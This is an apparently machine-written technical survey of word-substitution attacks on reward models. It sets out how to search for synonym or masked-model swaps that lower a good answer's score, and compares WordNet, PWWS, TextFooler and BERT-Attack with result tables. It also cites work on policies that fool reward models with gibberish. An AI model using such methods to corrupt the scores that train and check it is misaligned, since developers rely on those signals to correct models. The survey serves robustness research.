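# Word-substitution attacks on reward models: synonym-based and context-aware methods

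## Reward models and the parts of a word-substitution attack

A word-substitution attack is a search that replaces words in a text one at a time until a model's output changes, while the attacker tries to preserve the meaning. Researchers first built such attacks against text classifiers, which sort texts into classes such as positive and negative reviews. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which presents a software library of attacks, gives a typical example. A sentiment classifier labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, but labelled it negative with 100% confidence when "spotless" replaced "perfect".

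The same kind of search works on reward models, which score AI systems' answers in place of human judges during training. The attacker takes an answer that people consider good and swaps words until its score falls. The lower score is a mistake if the answer still means the same and reads as well as before, but it may be correct if the swaps damaged the answer. Whether the swaps do damage depends heavily on where the replacement words come from, and researchers disagree about which source to use. Some draw them from a fixed synonym source. Others use a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides, or ask a large language model to rewrite the passage.

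### How a reward model learns its scores

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Developers usually start from an existing language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of the text into the score, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. They train the model on preference pairs, each containing a prompt, a chosen response that people preferred, and a rejected response.

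People supply only comparisons, so the developers need a rule that connects comparisons to scores. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which Zermelo documented in 1928 and Bradley and Terry rediscovered in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023). It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength p, and that a judge prefers item i to item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). A score can be any number, positive or negative, so the strength becomes e^r, where r is the score. Dividing top and bottom by e^(r_i) then gives

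P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 2 points gives about 0.88, and a deficit of 2 points about 0.12. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the human choice:

loss = −log [ 1 / (1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected)) ].

The loss is about 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one and about 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower, so the largest corrections come from pairs that the model misranks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. It treats the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation to a more complicated human feedback process, useful because the loss is simple.

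Both formulas depend only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score under one prompt changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) writes the shifted score as r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), where x is the prompt, y the response and c any function of the prompt alone. Training leaves c free, so a score of 4 under one prompt and a score of 1 under another do not by themselves show that the first response is better. To work around this, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) shifted all its reward model's scores before using the model, so that answers written by its human labelers averaged zero.

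In practice, raw scores carry some information across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pooled rated responses to many prompts and kept the 30% with the highest scores. They also tried subtracting from each score the average for its prompt, estimated from separately generated responses, before selecting. This made the kept set worse for all six reward models in their main analysis, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4, so the prompt averages had been helping the selection. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't guarantee this help, however, and *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) also points out that the loss doesn't set a common scale across prompts.

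A word-substitution attack compares an original response with an edited response to the same prompt, so the score drop (the original's score minus the edited version's) cancels any offset the prompt adds. For a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, a drop of 2 means the model predicts that people would pick the original about 88% of the time. This interpretation does not apply to reward models trained on numerical ratings, whose scores are in different units, so the same drop may not be equally serious on two models.

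### What the attacker wants

Attackers have tried to make reward models lower the score of a good response, raise the score of a rejected response, or flip a preference pair. A flip means that the reward model ranks the pair correctly before an edit and wrongly after it.

Suppose the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. An edit flips the pair if it lowers the chosen response's score by more than 1.5 points or raises the rejected response's score by more than 1.5. An edit that lowers the chosen response's score by 1.0 does not flip the pair, but the model has still scored an answer lower because of its wording. Counting flips misses such cases and makes the result depend on the rejected response's score.

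The attacks considered here lower a good response's score. Most published attacks on reward models instead try to flip the preference between two responses or raise a score. Raised scores matter in practice because, during training, the AI system learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, describe that system as an adversary that exploits the reward model's weak spots. Their swap attacks edit the rejected response and succeed when it outscores the chosen one. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also looks for poor responses with high scores. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, trained a model to produce non-linguistic text. Their two variants averaged 33.64 and 43.78 points on a leading reward model, compared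 with 17.48 for reference answers by GPT-5.

The definition in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) requires a flip, in which the reward model reverses its ranking of two responses after an edit while people still prefer the same one. The attack may rewrite both responses, so the flip can come from a lower score for the preferred response, a higher score for the other, or both.

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) comes closest to the goal of lowering scores. Pathmanathan and Huang looked for responses that people would still class as preferred but that the reward model scores too low. They generated new answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time instead of swapping words in an existing answer. At each step, they took the most probable next tokens from a language model aligned with the human preferences and steered the choice among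 them towards a low reward score. Two cruder baselines, random edits and prompts that asked a large model to vary particular attributes of a response, found wrongly scored rejected responses but failed on preferred ones. This suggests that an attacker who wants low scores for good answers has to consult the reward model during the search, though the experiment used only one round of sampling per test example and so does not settle how hard the task is.

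### Four parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues break every attack on a language model into a goal function, a transformation, a set of constraints and a search method. This scheme has become a common way to compare attacks.

The goal defines what counts as success. The transformation supplies the candidates, which are the words the attacker may try at a given position. They can come from WordNet (an English lexical database that groups words into sets of synonyms), from word vectors as in the attack TextFooler, or from a masked language model as in BERT-Attack. A constraint is a test that an edit must pass. Constraints often require the new word to have the same part of speech, or use a sentence-similarity filter, which rejects an edit if a sentence encoder (a model that turns sentences into vectors) gives the new text a vector too different from the original's. The attacker needs valid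 edits, meaning ones that human readers agree keep the meaning and read acceptably, and all constraints are automatic substitutes for that judgment. The search method determines which words to change and in what order.

Separating the parts lets a researcher change one and keep the others. For example, Morris and colleagues note that adapting TextFooler from classifiers to translation systems requires only a new goal function. To adapt an attack on a classifier to a reward model, the attacker replaces the probability of the correct class with the reward score and searches for the edit that lowers the score most. An attack on a classifier succeeds when the input crosses a class boundary, but a reward score has no such boundary to mark success.

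The attacker must therefore choose a stopping rule, such as a minimum score drop, a fixed number of edits, or a score below that of the rejected response. This choice affects the attack success rate (the share of attacked examples on which the attack reaches its goal within its budget), and a low threshold can make any reward model look fragile.

### Finding the words that matter

Trying every combination of swaps is impractical because a text of W words with T candidates for each has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions. Even ten words with three candidates each give 1,048,575. Most attacks therefore start by ranking the words by importance, and three measures are common.

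Deletion removes one word, rescores the text and records the fall in score. Masking does the same but replaces the word with an unknown-word placeholder, which keeps the sentence the same length. Both need one scoring per word and access only to the model's scores. Both also damage the sentence, so part of any fall may come from broken grammar. A gradient measure ranks words by how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in the vector that represents each word. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* applies this measure to the reward score itself. One backward pass covers every word, but the attacker needs the model's weights. Because the measure uses only the size of the gradient, it identifies words where the score could move but not which swaps would lower it.

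*Learning to Attack* (Zang, Hou and colleagues, 2020) classifies attacks by how much access to the model they need. Gradient-based attacks need the full model, score-based attacks need only its scores, decision-based attacks need only its final decision, and blind attacks need no access. All four are possible against a reward model with public weights, and deletion and masking still work against a private one that returns scores.

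### Choosing the swaps

Greedy search with importance ranking goes down the ranked list, tries all the candidates for each word, and keeps the one that moves the output furthest towards the goal. Half of the 16 attacks that Morris and colleagues catalogued use it. Plain greedy search skips the ranking and tries every candidate at every position before each swap. Beam search does the same but keeps several of the best texts at each step instead of one. Genetic search keeps a population of altered texts. In each round it picks a random word in each text and makes the best swap there, then mixes pairs of texts, favouring the more successful ones. All four need only scores, unless the ranking uses gradients.

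Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) compared these searches in *Searching for a Search Method*, holding the candidates and constraints fixed. The figures below are for a BERT classifier on Yelp reviews. The three candidate sources are counter-fitted word vectors (adjusted so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart) and the lexical databases WordNet and HowNet.

| Search | Success, counter-fitted vectors | Success, WordNet | Success, HowNet | Average queries, WordNet |
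|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked greedy, random order | 29.9% | 53.9% | 72.3% | 118 |
| Ranked greedy, gradient | 33.2% | 53.7% | 77.6% | 94 |
| Ranked greedy, masking | 33.2% | 55.3% | 92.3% | 232 |
| Ranked greedy, deletion | 33.7% | 54.3% | 91.9% | 238 |
| Plain greedy | 39.5% | 63.2% | 93.2% | 1,480 |
| Beam search, 8 texts | 42.7% | 67.3% | 95.6% | 9,674 |
| Genetic search | 37.6% | 62.1% | 89.3% | 8,257 |

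Ranking the words by deletion gained about 20 percentage points over taking them in random order with HowNet candidates, but almost nothing with WordNet candidates. The candidate source affected the results far more than the search did. Ranked greedy search with deletion went from 33.7% to 91.9% on the same classifier and reviews when the source changed. The constraints also differed a little between the three columns, so the source does not explain the whole gap. Yoo and colleagues warn that permitting more edits amounts to loosening the definition of a valid edit. The HowNet results may be high partly because more bad edits got through.

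The number of scorings a search needs matters more for reward models than for classifiers of short reviews, because the answers that reward models score can be long. For an answer of W words with T candidate substitutes each, ranked greedy search needs on the order of W × T scorings, while the number for plain greedy and beam search grows with the square of the answer's length. With 200 words and ten candidates each, ranked greedy search needs roughly 2,000 scorings, and plain greedy search needs roughly 400,000 in the worst case. A researcher who allows too few scorings may therefore stop the search early and wrongly conclude that the model is robust. Tamber and colleagues allowed up to 512 steps of 256 candidate texts each against reward models and other scoring models, and reported that smaller limits made the models look misleadingly robust.

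### One greedy round by hand

Suppose someone with a mild fever asks what to do, and the answer is "Drink plenty of water and rest until the fever passes." The reward model gives the full answer 3.0 (all scores here are invented). The attacker deletes each of the ten words in turn and rescores what is left.

| Deleted word | Score without it | Fall | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drink | 2.1 | 0.9 | 3 |
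| plenty | 2.6 | 0.4 | 6 |
| of | 2.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| water | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2 |
| and | 2.8 | 0.2 | 8 |
| rest | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1 |
| until | 2.7 | 0.3 | 7 |
| the | 3.0 | 0.0 | 10 |
| fever | 2.3 | 0.7 | 4 |
| passes | 2.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

"Rest" ranks first. Its candidates, "relax", "sleep" and "repose", all pass the constraints, and the answers containing them score 2.4, 3.1 and 1.7 respectively. The attacker discards "sleep", which raises the score, and keeps "repose", which lowers it most, by 1.3. Under the Bradley-Terry interpretation, the model predicts that people would choose the original wording over this one about 79% of the time. They might well do so, since "repose" has the right dictionary sense but sounds odd in advice about a fever.

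The round took 14 scorings: one for the original, ten for the deletions and three for the candidates. The next round keeps "repose" and tries the candidates for "water", comparing each score with 1.7. Plain greedy search would have tried three candidates at each of the ten positions before its first swap. That would have taken 30 scorings instead of 13, not counting the original, but it might have found a larger drop at a word that deletion ranked lower.

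## The case for fixed synonym sources: WordNet and word vectors

A lower score counts as a mistake only if the edited answer keeps its meaning. The case for fixed synonym sources is that replacement words should therefore come from a source that people built to record sameness of meaning, such as a thesaurus. A masked language model instead rates words by how well they fit a gap, and in "see a doctor if it stays ___" the word "low" fits about as well as "high".

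Fixed sources also need little compute. A thesaurus lookup needs no model, and an attacker who uses word vectors can compute every word's nearest neighbours once and store them. After that, only scoring the edited texts takes much compute. Fixed sources are also easy to inspect. When an attack produces a strange sentence, a reader can find the entry that supplied the word, see which sense it belongs to and remove it from the list.

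A third argument is that a fixed source can be more independent of the attacked model. Developers build reward models from language models, and a language model that proposes substitutes may have learned from much the same text, so its proposals may reflect patterns that the two models share. A list compiled by lexicographers has no such link. It also supplies the same substitutes for every reward model, which makes comparisons between models cleaner. The independence argument is weaker for word vectors, which also come from running text.

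Fixed synonym sources offer the same candidates for a word in every sentence, which makes them predictable but also causes most of their errors.

### WordNet and the naive attack

Miller (1995) explains in *WordNet* that the database groups synonyms by sense rather than by word. It represents each sense by the set of words that share it, and a set may contain only one word. By 1995 it held more than 166,000 word-sense pairs. A word with several senses belongs to several sets. "Trunk", for instance, has separate sets for a part of a car, a part of a tree, a torso and an elephant's nose, and "boot" is a synonym only in the first.

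Two words in the same WordNet synonym set are interchangeable in the sense that set represents, but perhaps in no other. To use WordNet properly, an attacker has to know which sense a word has in the text, and looking the word up doesn't show which one. The naive attack ignores the word's sense and pools the members of every set that contains it as candidates.

The pool for "record" mixes synonyms for different senses of the word. Learn That Word, a vocabulary site that reproduces WordNet's synonyms, lists "book", "criminal record", "disc", "platter" and "track record" for the noun, and "register", "enter", "tape", "read", "show", "commemorate" and "immortalize" for the verb. A part-of-speech check removes the verbs when the text uses the noun, but it keeps "platter" and "criminal record".

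### Three swaps in a sentence about blood pressure

Suppose an answer about looking after blood pressure includes "Keep a record of your blood pressure and see a doctor if it stays high". The naive attack can turn this into "Keep a platter of your blood pressure and date a doctor if it stays gamy". All three swaps come from entries in Open English Wordnet (2024), an open continuation of Princeton WordNet.

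| Swap | Set that allows it | Sense of that set |
|---|---|---|
| record → platter | phonograph record, phonograph recording, record, disk, disc, platter | a sound recording on a grooved disk |
| see → date | go steady, go out, date, see | to have a steady relationship with someone |
| high → gamy | gamey, gamy, high | of meat, smelling spoiled |

The entries are correct. In a music shop, a "platter" is a record, and Open English Wordnet correctly treats "seeing" someone as dating them. DanNet's *ili:i5763* (2023), a page of a Danish sister database, traces the gamy entry to Princeton's WordNet 3.0, so it is not unique to the newer edition. The attack caused the errors by taking each replacement from the wrong sense of the original word. All three replacements have the same part of speech as the originals, so a part-of-speech check would not catch them.

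Identifying each word's sense first and using only that sense's synonym set would fix this, but it leaves almost nothing to swap in this sentence. In Open English Wordnet, the document sense of "record" has only one member, "record" itself. The verb "see" has 24 senses in the WordNet-based *English Dictionary*, including going to see someone for professional reasons (number 11) and dating (number 16). HyperDic's *see* entry, also drawn from WordNet, lists no synonym for the professional sense.

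Strict sense selection would also discard a good candidate. "Visit a doctor" is a good way to say "see a doctor", but HyperDic lists "visit" under a different sense of "see", going to see a place, as for entertainment. The naive pool contains "visit" only because it includes synonyms from every sense.

Coarser senses don't solve this. The University of Colorado's *see-v; 7 Senses* reduces "see" to seven meanings, and one of them, meeting someone socially or professionally, covers both seeing a therapist and seeing another woman. An attacker who matched senses at that level would in principle recover "visit" as a substitute, but would also admit "date". A success rate for WordNet candidates therefore combines results from true synonyms and words with the wrong sense, without showing the proportion of each.

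Besides wrong senses, bad swaps can come from wrong word forms. WordNet lists words in their dictionary forms, so an attacker who replaces "stays" with "remain" has to change it to "remains". Otherwise the answer says "if it remain high", which keeps the meaning but breaks the grammar, and a reward model that lowers the score for grammar has made no mistake. Software can correct the form, because WordNet also stores irregular forms such as "saw" and "seen" with their verb.

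Replacing one word in a set phrase can break the phrase even when the synonym has the right sense and form. "Blood pressure" names a single measurement, and replacing "pressure" with "force" gives "blood force", which patients wouldn't recognise. An attack that goes through a text word by word doesn't protect such phrases. An attacker could protect them by looking them up whole, since WordNet has entries of more than one word, such as "phonograph record" and "go steady".

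### PWWS, a greedy attack on WordNet synonyms

The best-known attack built on WordNet is PWWS (probability weighted word saliency), which Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) designed for text classifiers in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*. Unlike the greedy search with importance ranking described earlier, PWWS finds the best swap for every word before it decides the order of the swaps.

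The attacker first measures each word's saliency, S. This is the masking measure of importance, applied to P, the probability of the correct class.

S_i = P(original text) − P(text with word i unknown)

Next, the attacker puts each WordNet synonym of word i into the original text in turn and keeps the one that lowers P most. Call the fall that it causes D_i. Words without synonyms drop out at this point. The attacker then combines the two numbers into a priority, H:

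H_i = [ e^(S_i) / Σ_k e^(S_k) ] × D_i

The part in square brackets is the softmax function, which turns the saliencies of all the words into positive weights that add up to 1. Finally, the attacker makes the chosen swaps from highest H to lowest and stops when the classifier's label changes.

This example shows how the weighting affects the three words from the blood-pressure sentence, using a hypothetical classifier that separates sound from unsound medical advice. The saliencies and falls are invented.

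| Swap | Saliency S | Fall D | Weight | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high → gamy | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.385 | 0.077 |
| see → date | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.315 | 0.079 |
| record → platter | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.300 | 0.066 |

PWWS takes "date" first, then "gamy", then "platter". Ranking by fall alone would swap "gamy" and "platter", and ranking by saliency alone would swap "date" and "gamy".

The weights lie close together because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so saliencies are small and the priority depends mostly on the fall. Reward scores have no such limits. If a reward model's scores were ten times as large, the weights would become 0.821, 0.111 and 0.067, and "gamy" would come first with a priority about six times that of "date". The order would then depend on the scale of the reward model's scores. Anyone who uses PWWS against a reward model has to rescale the scores first, or the attack will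 behave differently from one model to the next.

PWWS also chooses every swap against the original text and never revisits the choice. For an answer of 200 words with ten synonyms each, the reward model scores the original once, 200 variants for the saliencies and 2,000 for the synonyms, plus the text after each swap. Because each swap is chosen separately, PWWS can't detect when two swaps that work well on their own cancel each other out.

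Ren and colleagues compared PWWS with four simpler methods that used the same WordNet synonyms. The results below are for a convolutional network (a pre-BERT type of classifier) that classified IMDB film reviews with 86.55% accuracy before any attack.

| How the attacker chose swaps | Accuracy after attack | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Random synonyms | 45.36% | 22.01% |
| Gradient estimate of each synonym's effect | 37.43% | 20.53% |
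| Best synonym, words in reading order | 10.00% | 15.06% |
| Best synonym, words in order of saliency | 9.64% | 14.38% |
| PWWS | 5.50% | 3.81% |

Every row uses the same candidates, so a better replacement order alone cut the share of replaced words from about 14% to under 4%. Fewer swaps help the case for fixed sources because they leave fewer chances to pick a synonym for the wrong sense of a word. The advantage shrinks when the task has more classes. On Yahoo! Answers, which has ten topics, PWWS replaced 25% to 35% of the words and still left the two classifiers with 53.00% and 57.71% accuracy. Ren and colleagues tested only convolutional and recurrent networks, not BERT.

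Their examples include good synonyms, such as "atomic" for "nuclear" and "petrol" for "gasoline", but also the naive attack's errors. A police "chief" became a "headman", a "good offer" became an "unspoilt" one, and the "volatility" of the biotech sector became "excitability". In a Yahoo! text, PWWS replaced "car boot sale" with "Railroad rush sale". The attack changed the classifier's label for that text, but the classifier's confidence in the original label was only 10.04%, barely above chance for ten topics.

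#### Swapping names and numbers

PWWS also uses substitutes that aren't synonyms. If a word is a named entity (a person, place, organisation or, in this attack, a number), the attack adds one more candidate, the most frequent entity of the same type in texts of the other classes. The most frequent number in positive film reviews was 7, so in a negative review with the line "i gave this movie 1/10", the attack replaced the rating with 7. The classifier then labelled the review positive with 89.77% confidence. Ren and colleagues present this as a success that needed one substitution where other methods needed many. But the swap removed the rating, which is some of the best evidence of what the reviewer thought.

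Entity swaps are worse in a factual answer. An answer that names Canberra as the capital of Australia becomes false when "Sydney" replaces "Canberra", even though the sentence is still grammatical and still names a city. An answer that gives a safe dose can become dangerous when the number changes. A reward model should lower the score in both cases, so these edits can't count as successful attacks. The tables in the PWWS study don't separate entity swaps from synonym swaps, so they can't show how much of the low replacement rate on IMDB depends on entity swaps.

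The version of PWWS in TextAttack, a software library of attacks, leaves out the entity swap because the swap needs the full dataset and its correct labels in advance. The original rule couldn't apply to a reward model anyway, since a reward model has no classes. The library version draws its substitutes from WordNet with only two constraints. The attacker may not change the same word twice and may not change stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"). There is no part-of-speech check or sentence-similarity filter that could keep "platter" out of the final text. A result reported for "PWWS" may therefore come from either the original attack or the library version.

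#### What the human readers checked

Ren and colleagues asked six crowd workers to classify original and altered texts, with 100 texts of each kind for each of three classifiers. The workers were less accurate on the altered texts. Their accuracy fell from 98% to 93% and from 93% to 88% on two sets of film reviews, and from 63.9% to 58.0% on news. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how likely it was that a machine had modified each text. Altered texts scored somewhat higher, for example 2.50 compared with 1.80 on the first set of reviews.

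This is fair evidence that people could still tell a good review from a bad one, but it's much weaker evidence for attacks on reward models. Clumsy wording like "headman" doesn't change whether a film review is positive or negative, but the right score for an answer depends partly on its wording, and a human reader might well prefer the answer without "headman".

### Word vectors that separate synonyms from antonyms

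A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word. The usual training methods give similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. Antonyms occur in similar contexts (blood pressure can be "high" or "low"), so ordinary vectors often place them close together. An attacker who used a word's nearest neighbours as synonyms could therefore reverse the advice in a response with a single swap.

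Counter-fitting, a method that Mrkšić and colleagues published in 2016, moves existing vectors to prevent this, according to Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. The attacker measures closeness with the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

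Counter-fitted vectors solve one of WordNet's problems but create others. Their vocabulary contains inflected words, so the neighbours of "stays" can include "remains" without any grammar software. The attacker can also set a cut-off for how close a neighbour must be. But each spelling has only one vector, so a lookup can't distinguish a phonograph record from a written record. Vectors also don't show when a word has no synonyms. WordNet returns an empty list for the written record, so the attacker knows to leave the word alone, whereas a vector search returns the 50 nearest words to "record" whether or not any of them is a synonym. The quality of the candidates therefore depends on the cut-off.

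### TextFooler step by step

TextFooler is the attack that made these vectors popular. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed it to work with access only to a classifier's scores. It starts with the deletion ranking, in which the importance I of a word w is the fall in the score F of the correct class Y:

I_w = F_Y(text) − F_Y(text without w)

If deleting w also changes the label to another class Z, the attacker adds the rise in Z's score, F_Z(text without w) − F_Z(text), so words whose removal changes the label rank higher. A reward model outputs only one score, so only the first formula applies to it.

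The attacker sorts the words by importance and drops the stop words. In the blood-pressure sentence, this removes seven of the 15 words and leaves "keep", "record", "blood", "pressure", "see", "doctor", "stays" and "high". Dropping stop words protects grammar. The copy of the list that TextAttack reproduces from the released code also includes "not", "no", "never", "until" and "unless", so TextFooler can't delete a negation or change a condition by swapping one of these words.

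For each remaining word, from the most important down, the attacker then takes these steps:

1. Collect the 50 nearest words in the counter-fitted vectors, keeping only those with a cosine of at least 0.7 to the original word.
2. Discard candidates with a different part of speech, according to an automatic tagger.
3. Put each surviving candidate into the text, and discard it if the Universal Sentence Encoder gives the new text a similarity below a threshold.
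4. Score the texts that remain. If any of them changes the label, choose the one most similar to the original text and stop.
5. If none does, keep the candidate that lowers the correct class's score most, provided that it lowers it at all, and go on to the next word.

The attack fails if the attacker reaches the end of the list without changing the label. The preference for similar texts in step 4 applies only to the last swap. For earlier swaps, the attacker discards candidates that are not similar enough and picks the most damaging of the rest.

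TextFooler, like PWWS, takes its candidate words from a fixed source. They come only from the counter-fitted vectors, and the Universal Sentence Encoder only rejects texts. People sometimes group TextFooler with the attacks that use a masked language model to propose words, perhaps because BERT is in the paper's title, but BERT is the model under attack.

#### The published settings and the released code

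Jin and colleagues' paper gives 0.7 as the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its substitute, but the TextAttack developers found that the released code uses 0.5, which allows more distant words. Later results reported for "TextFooler" may rest on either setting.

The released program is looser than the paper on words, but an error makes its sentence filter much stricter than the nominal setting. The paper states no threshold for this filter. The code was supposed to measure similarity as 1 minus the angle between the two sentence vectors divided by π, with a minimum of 0.5, which would allow angles up to 90 degrees and reject hardly anything. According to TextAttack, the code omits the division by π, so the filter rejects angles above half a radian, about 29 degrees, which is equivalent to a minimum cosine of about 0.88.

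In the paper's description, the sentence check compares each new text with the source, but in the pseudocode it compares each new text with the current, already altered one. The TextAttack version follows the pseudocode. Small changes can therefore add up, with every step passing the check while the final text moves away from the original. The TextAttack version also checks a window of 15 words and skips shorter texts, so the ten-word fever answer in the worked example above would get no sentence check.

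### TextFooler's results on BERT classifiers

Jin and colleagues attacked several types of classifier, including BERT-base (110 million parameters), using 1,000 test examples per dataset. The first five rows below are classification tasks. In the last two, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and the attacker edits only the second sentence. The fifth column, calculated from the accuracies, gives the share of originally correct predictions that the attack overturned.

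| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correct labels lost | Words changed | Scorings per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, film-review sentences | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 86.6% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB, film reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 85.0% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp, business reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 93.2% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG's News, news topics | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 86.7% | 22.0% | 357 |
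| Fake News, real or fake articles | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 80.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| SNLI, entailment | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 95.5% | 18.5% | 60 |
| MultiNLI, entailment (matched set) | 11 | 85.1% | 9.6% | 88.7% | 15.2% | 78 |

The paper's discussion gives slightly different accuracies for Yelp, 95.6% before and 6.8% after, but the difference doesn't affect the result.

These numbers were striking in 2019 because researchers regarded the model as unusually robust. They are now mainly of historical interest, since the target was a small classifier by current standards, not a reward model. The edit rates are also higher than they look. Changing 13.9% of the words, as on Yelp, would mean changing about 28 words in a 200-word answer, and each change could introduce a wrong sense or break a phrase.

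The number of scorings an attack needs carries over more directly to reward models. On the three datasets with the longest texts, TextFooler needed about five scorings per word, far fewer than its 50 candidates per word would suggest, because its filters remove many candidates and its search stops at the first success. At that rate, an attack on a 200-word answer would take about 1,000 scorings, or more if it had to achieve a large score drop before stopping.

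On one dataset of real and fake articles, Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the classifier label a real article as fake and much harder to do the reverse. Odd word choices may themselves be a sign of a fake article, so clumsy substitutions would make the first attack easier and the second harder. Reward models could show the same asymmetry, since clumsy words can make a good answer worse but can rarely make a bad one better. Attacks that lower scores would then look more successful than attacks that raise them, partly because the substitutions had made the answers worse.

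#### Which parts of the attack mattered

To test the importance ranking, Jin and colleagues replaced it with a random choice of words and changed the same share of words as before. BERT's accuracy after the attack was then 68.3% on MR, 80.8% on AG's News and 59.2% on SNLI, compared with 11.5%, 12.5% and 4.0% with the ranking. Yoo and colleagues, however, found that a random order did almost as well as deletion with counter-fitted candidates. The results probably differ because Jin and colleagues fixed the share of changed words. A random-order search that can keep going will eventually reach the important words, but one limited to a fixed share will often miss them, so the ranking matters for an attacker who wants few edits.

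Removing the sentence-similarity filter made less difference. On MR, BERT's accuracy after the attack fell from 11.5% to 6.2%, and the average similarity of the altered texts fell from 0.65 to 0.58. On IMDB, accuracy fell from 13.6% to 11.2% and similarity from 0.86 to 0.82. In one film review, the attack changed "melrose place", the television series, to "melrose mise" without the filter and "melrose spot" with it. "Spot" is a more sensible word, but both versions break the name. In another review, with the filter on, "computer animated faces are very expressive" became "computer animated face are very affective". The filter seems to remove the worst neighbours but doesn't reliably catch inflection errors or damaged names. Jin and colleagues also note that the encoder is less sensitive to changes of meaning in sentences under about 20 words.

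#### Did the meaning survive?

The transfer tests offer some indirect support. Jin and colleagues tested two other classifiers, a convolutional and a recurrent network, on the altered IMDB reviews that fooled BERT. These labelled 84.1% and 85.1% of them correctly, not far below their roughly 90% on the original reviews. If the swaps had destroyed the sentiment, the other models should have failed as well, so for long reviews BERT's own weaknesses seem to explain many of the errors. On SNLI's short sentences, the two other models got only 58.2% and 54.6% right. That could mean the models share a weakness, or that one swap in eight words often changes the correct label.

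The human evaluation covered 100 altered texts from MR, made to fool a recurrent network, and 100 from SNLI, made to fool BERT. Two native English speakers judged each item. Their labels for the altered and original texts agreed 92% of the time on MR and 85% on SNLI. They rated the grammar of the altered MR sentences 4.01 out of 5, compared with 4.22 for the originals. On SNLI, the ratings were 4.27 and 4.50. They also scored each altered text's similarity to its original as 1 for similar, 0.5 for ambiguous or 0 for dissimilar, and the averages were 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI. These results are good for the attack, but "similar" is a lenient standard for two sentences that differ by a word or two, and a later audit that asked readers directly about meaning had much less favourable results.

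Jin and colleagues list the errors that remained. Some substitutes had the wrong sense, as when "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other", which also has the wrong inflection. Some were ungrammatical, as in "A man with headphones is motorcycle", where the original had "biking". Others changed a sentence's meaning without making it look wrong. Replacing "kid" with "girl" gives a natural sentence about a running child, but nothing in the premise shows that the child is a girl, so the correct label changes from "follows" to "may or may not be true". A part-of-speech tagger can't detect this, and cosine similarity between words is a poor guide because "kid" and "girl" are close in meaning. In a factual answer, the same kind of swap adds a claim that wasn't in the original.

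## The case for context: substitutes proposed by a masked language model

Most of the bad swaps from WordNet and word vectors occur because the attacker looks up a word without reading its sentence. Supporters of context-aware methods argue that a better list would not help, because no word has a fixed set of acceptable replacements. "Poor" can become "terrible" in a complaint about a restaurant and "needy" in a sentence about a family. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example "The restaurant service was poor", for which a synonym lookup may return "broke".

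A masked language model takes the whole sentence into account when it proposes substitutes. If "see" is hidden in the blood-pressure answer's "see a doctor if it stays high", the model should rate "visit" and "call" far above "date". WordNet couldn't do this because choosing one sense lost "visit" and pooling all the senses let in "date". The model also reduces problems with word forms. If "stays" is hidden, "remains" fits the gap and "remain" doesn't, so the attacker needs no extra software to correct endings.

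A masked model can also propose substitutes for words that a synonym source lacks. *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a news story about the government's "cybersecurity" chief. TextFooler can't attack that word because its vocabulary doesn't include it, but the paper's masked model proposes "security", "surveillance", "cryptography", "intelligence" and "encryption". Answers to technical questions contain many such words, and an attacker who has to skip them tests a reward model only on ordinary vocabulary.

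In 2020, three attacks on classifiers, BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE, used a masked language model to propose substitutes based on context. More recently, Tamber and colleagues used swaps proposed by a masked model against reward models.

### BERT-Attack step by step

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses BERT to attack classifiers fine-tuned from BERT. The attacker first measures each word's importance by masking it and recording the change in the correct class's logit, the raw number a classifier computes before converting its outputs into probabilities. A logit, like a reward score, has no upper or lower limit, so a reward score can replace it without rescaling. The attacker then keeps only the most important ε percent of the words.

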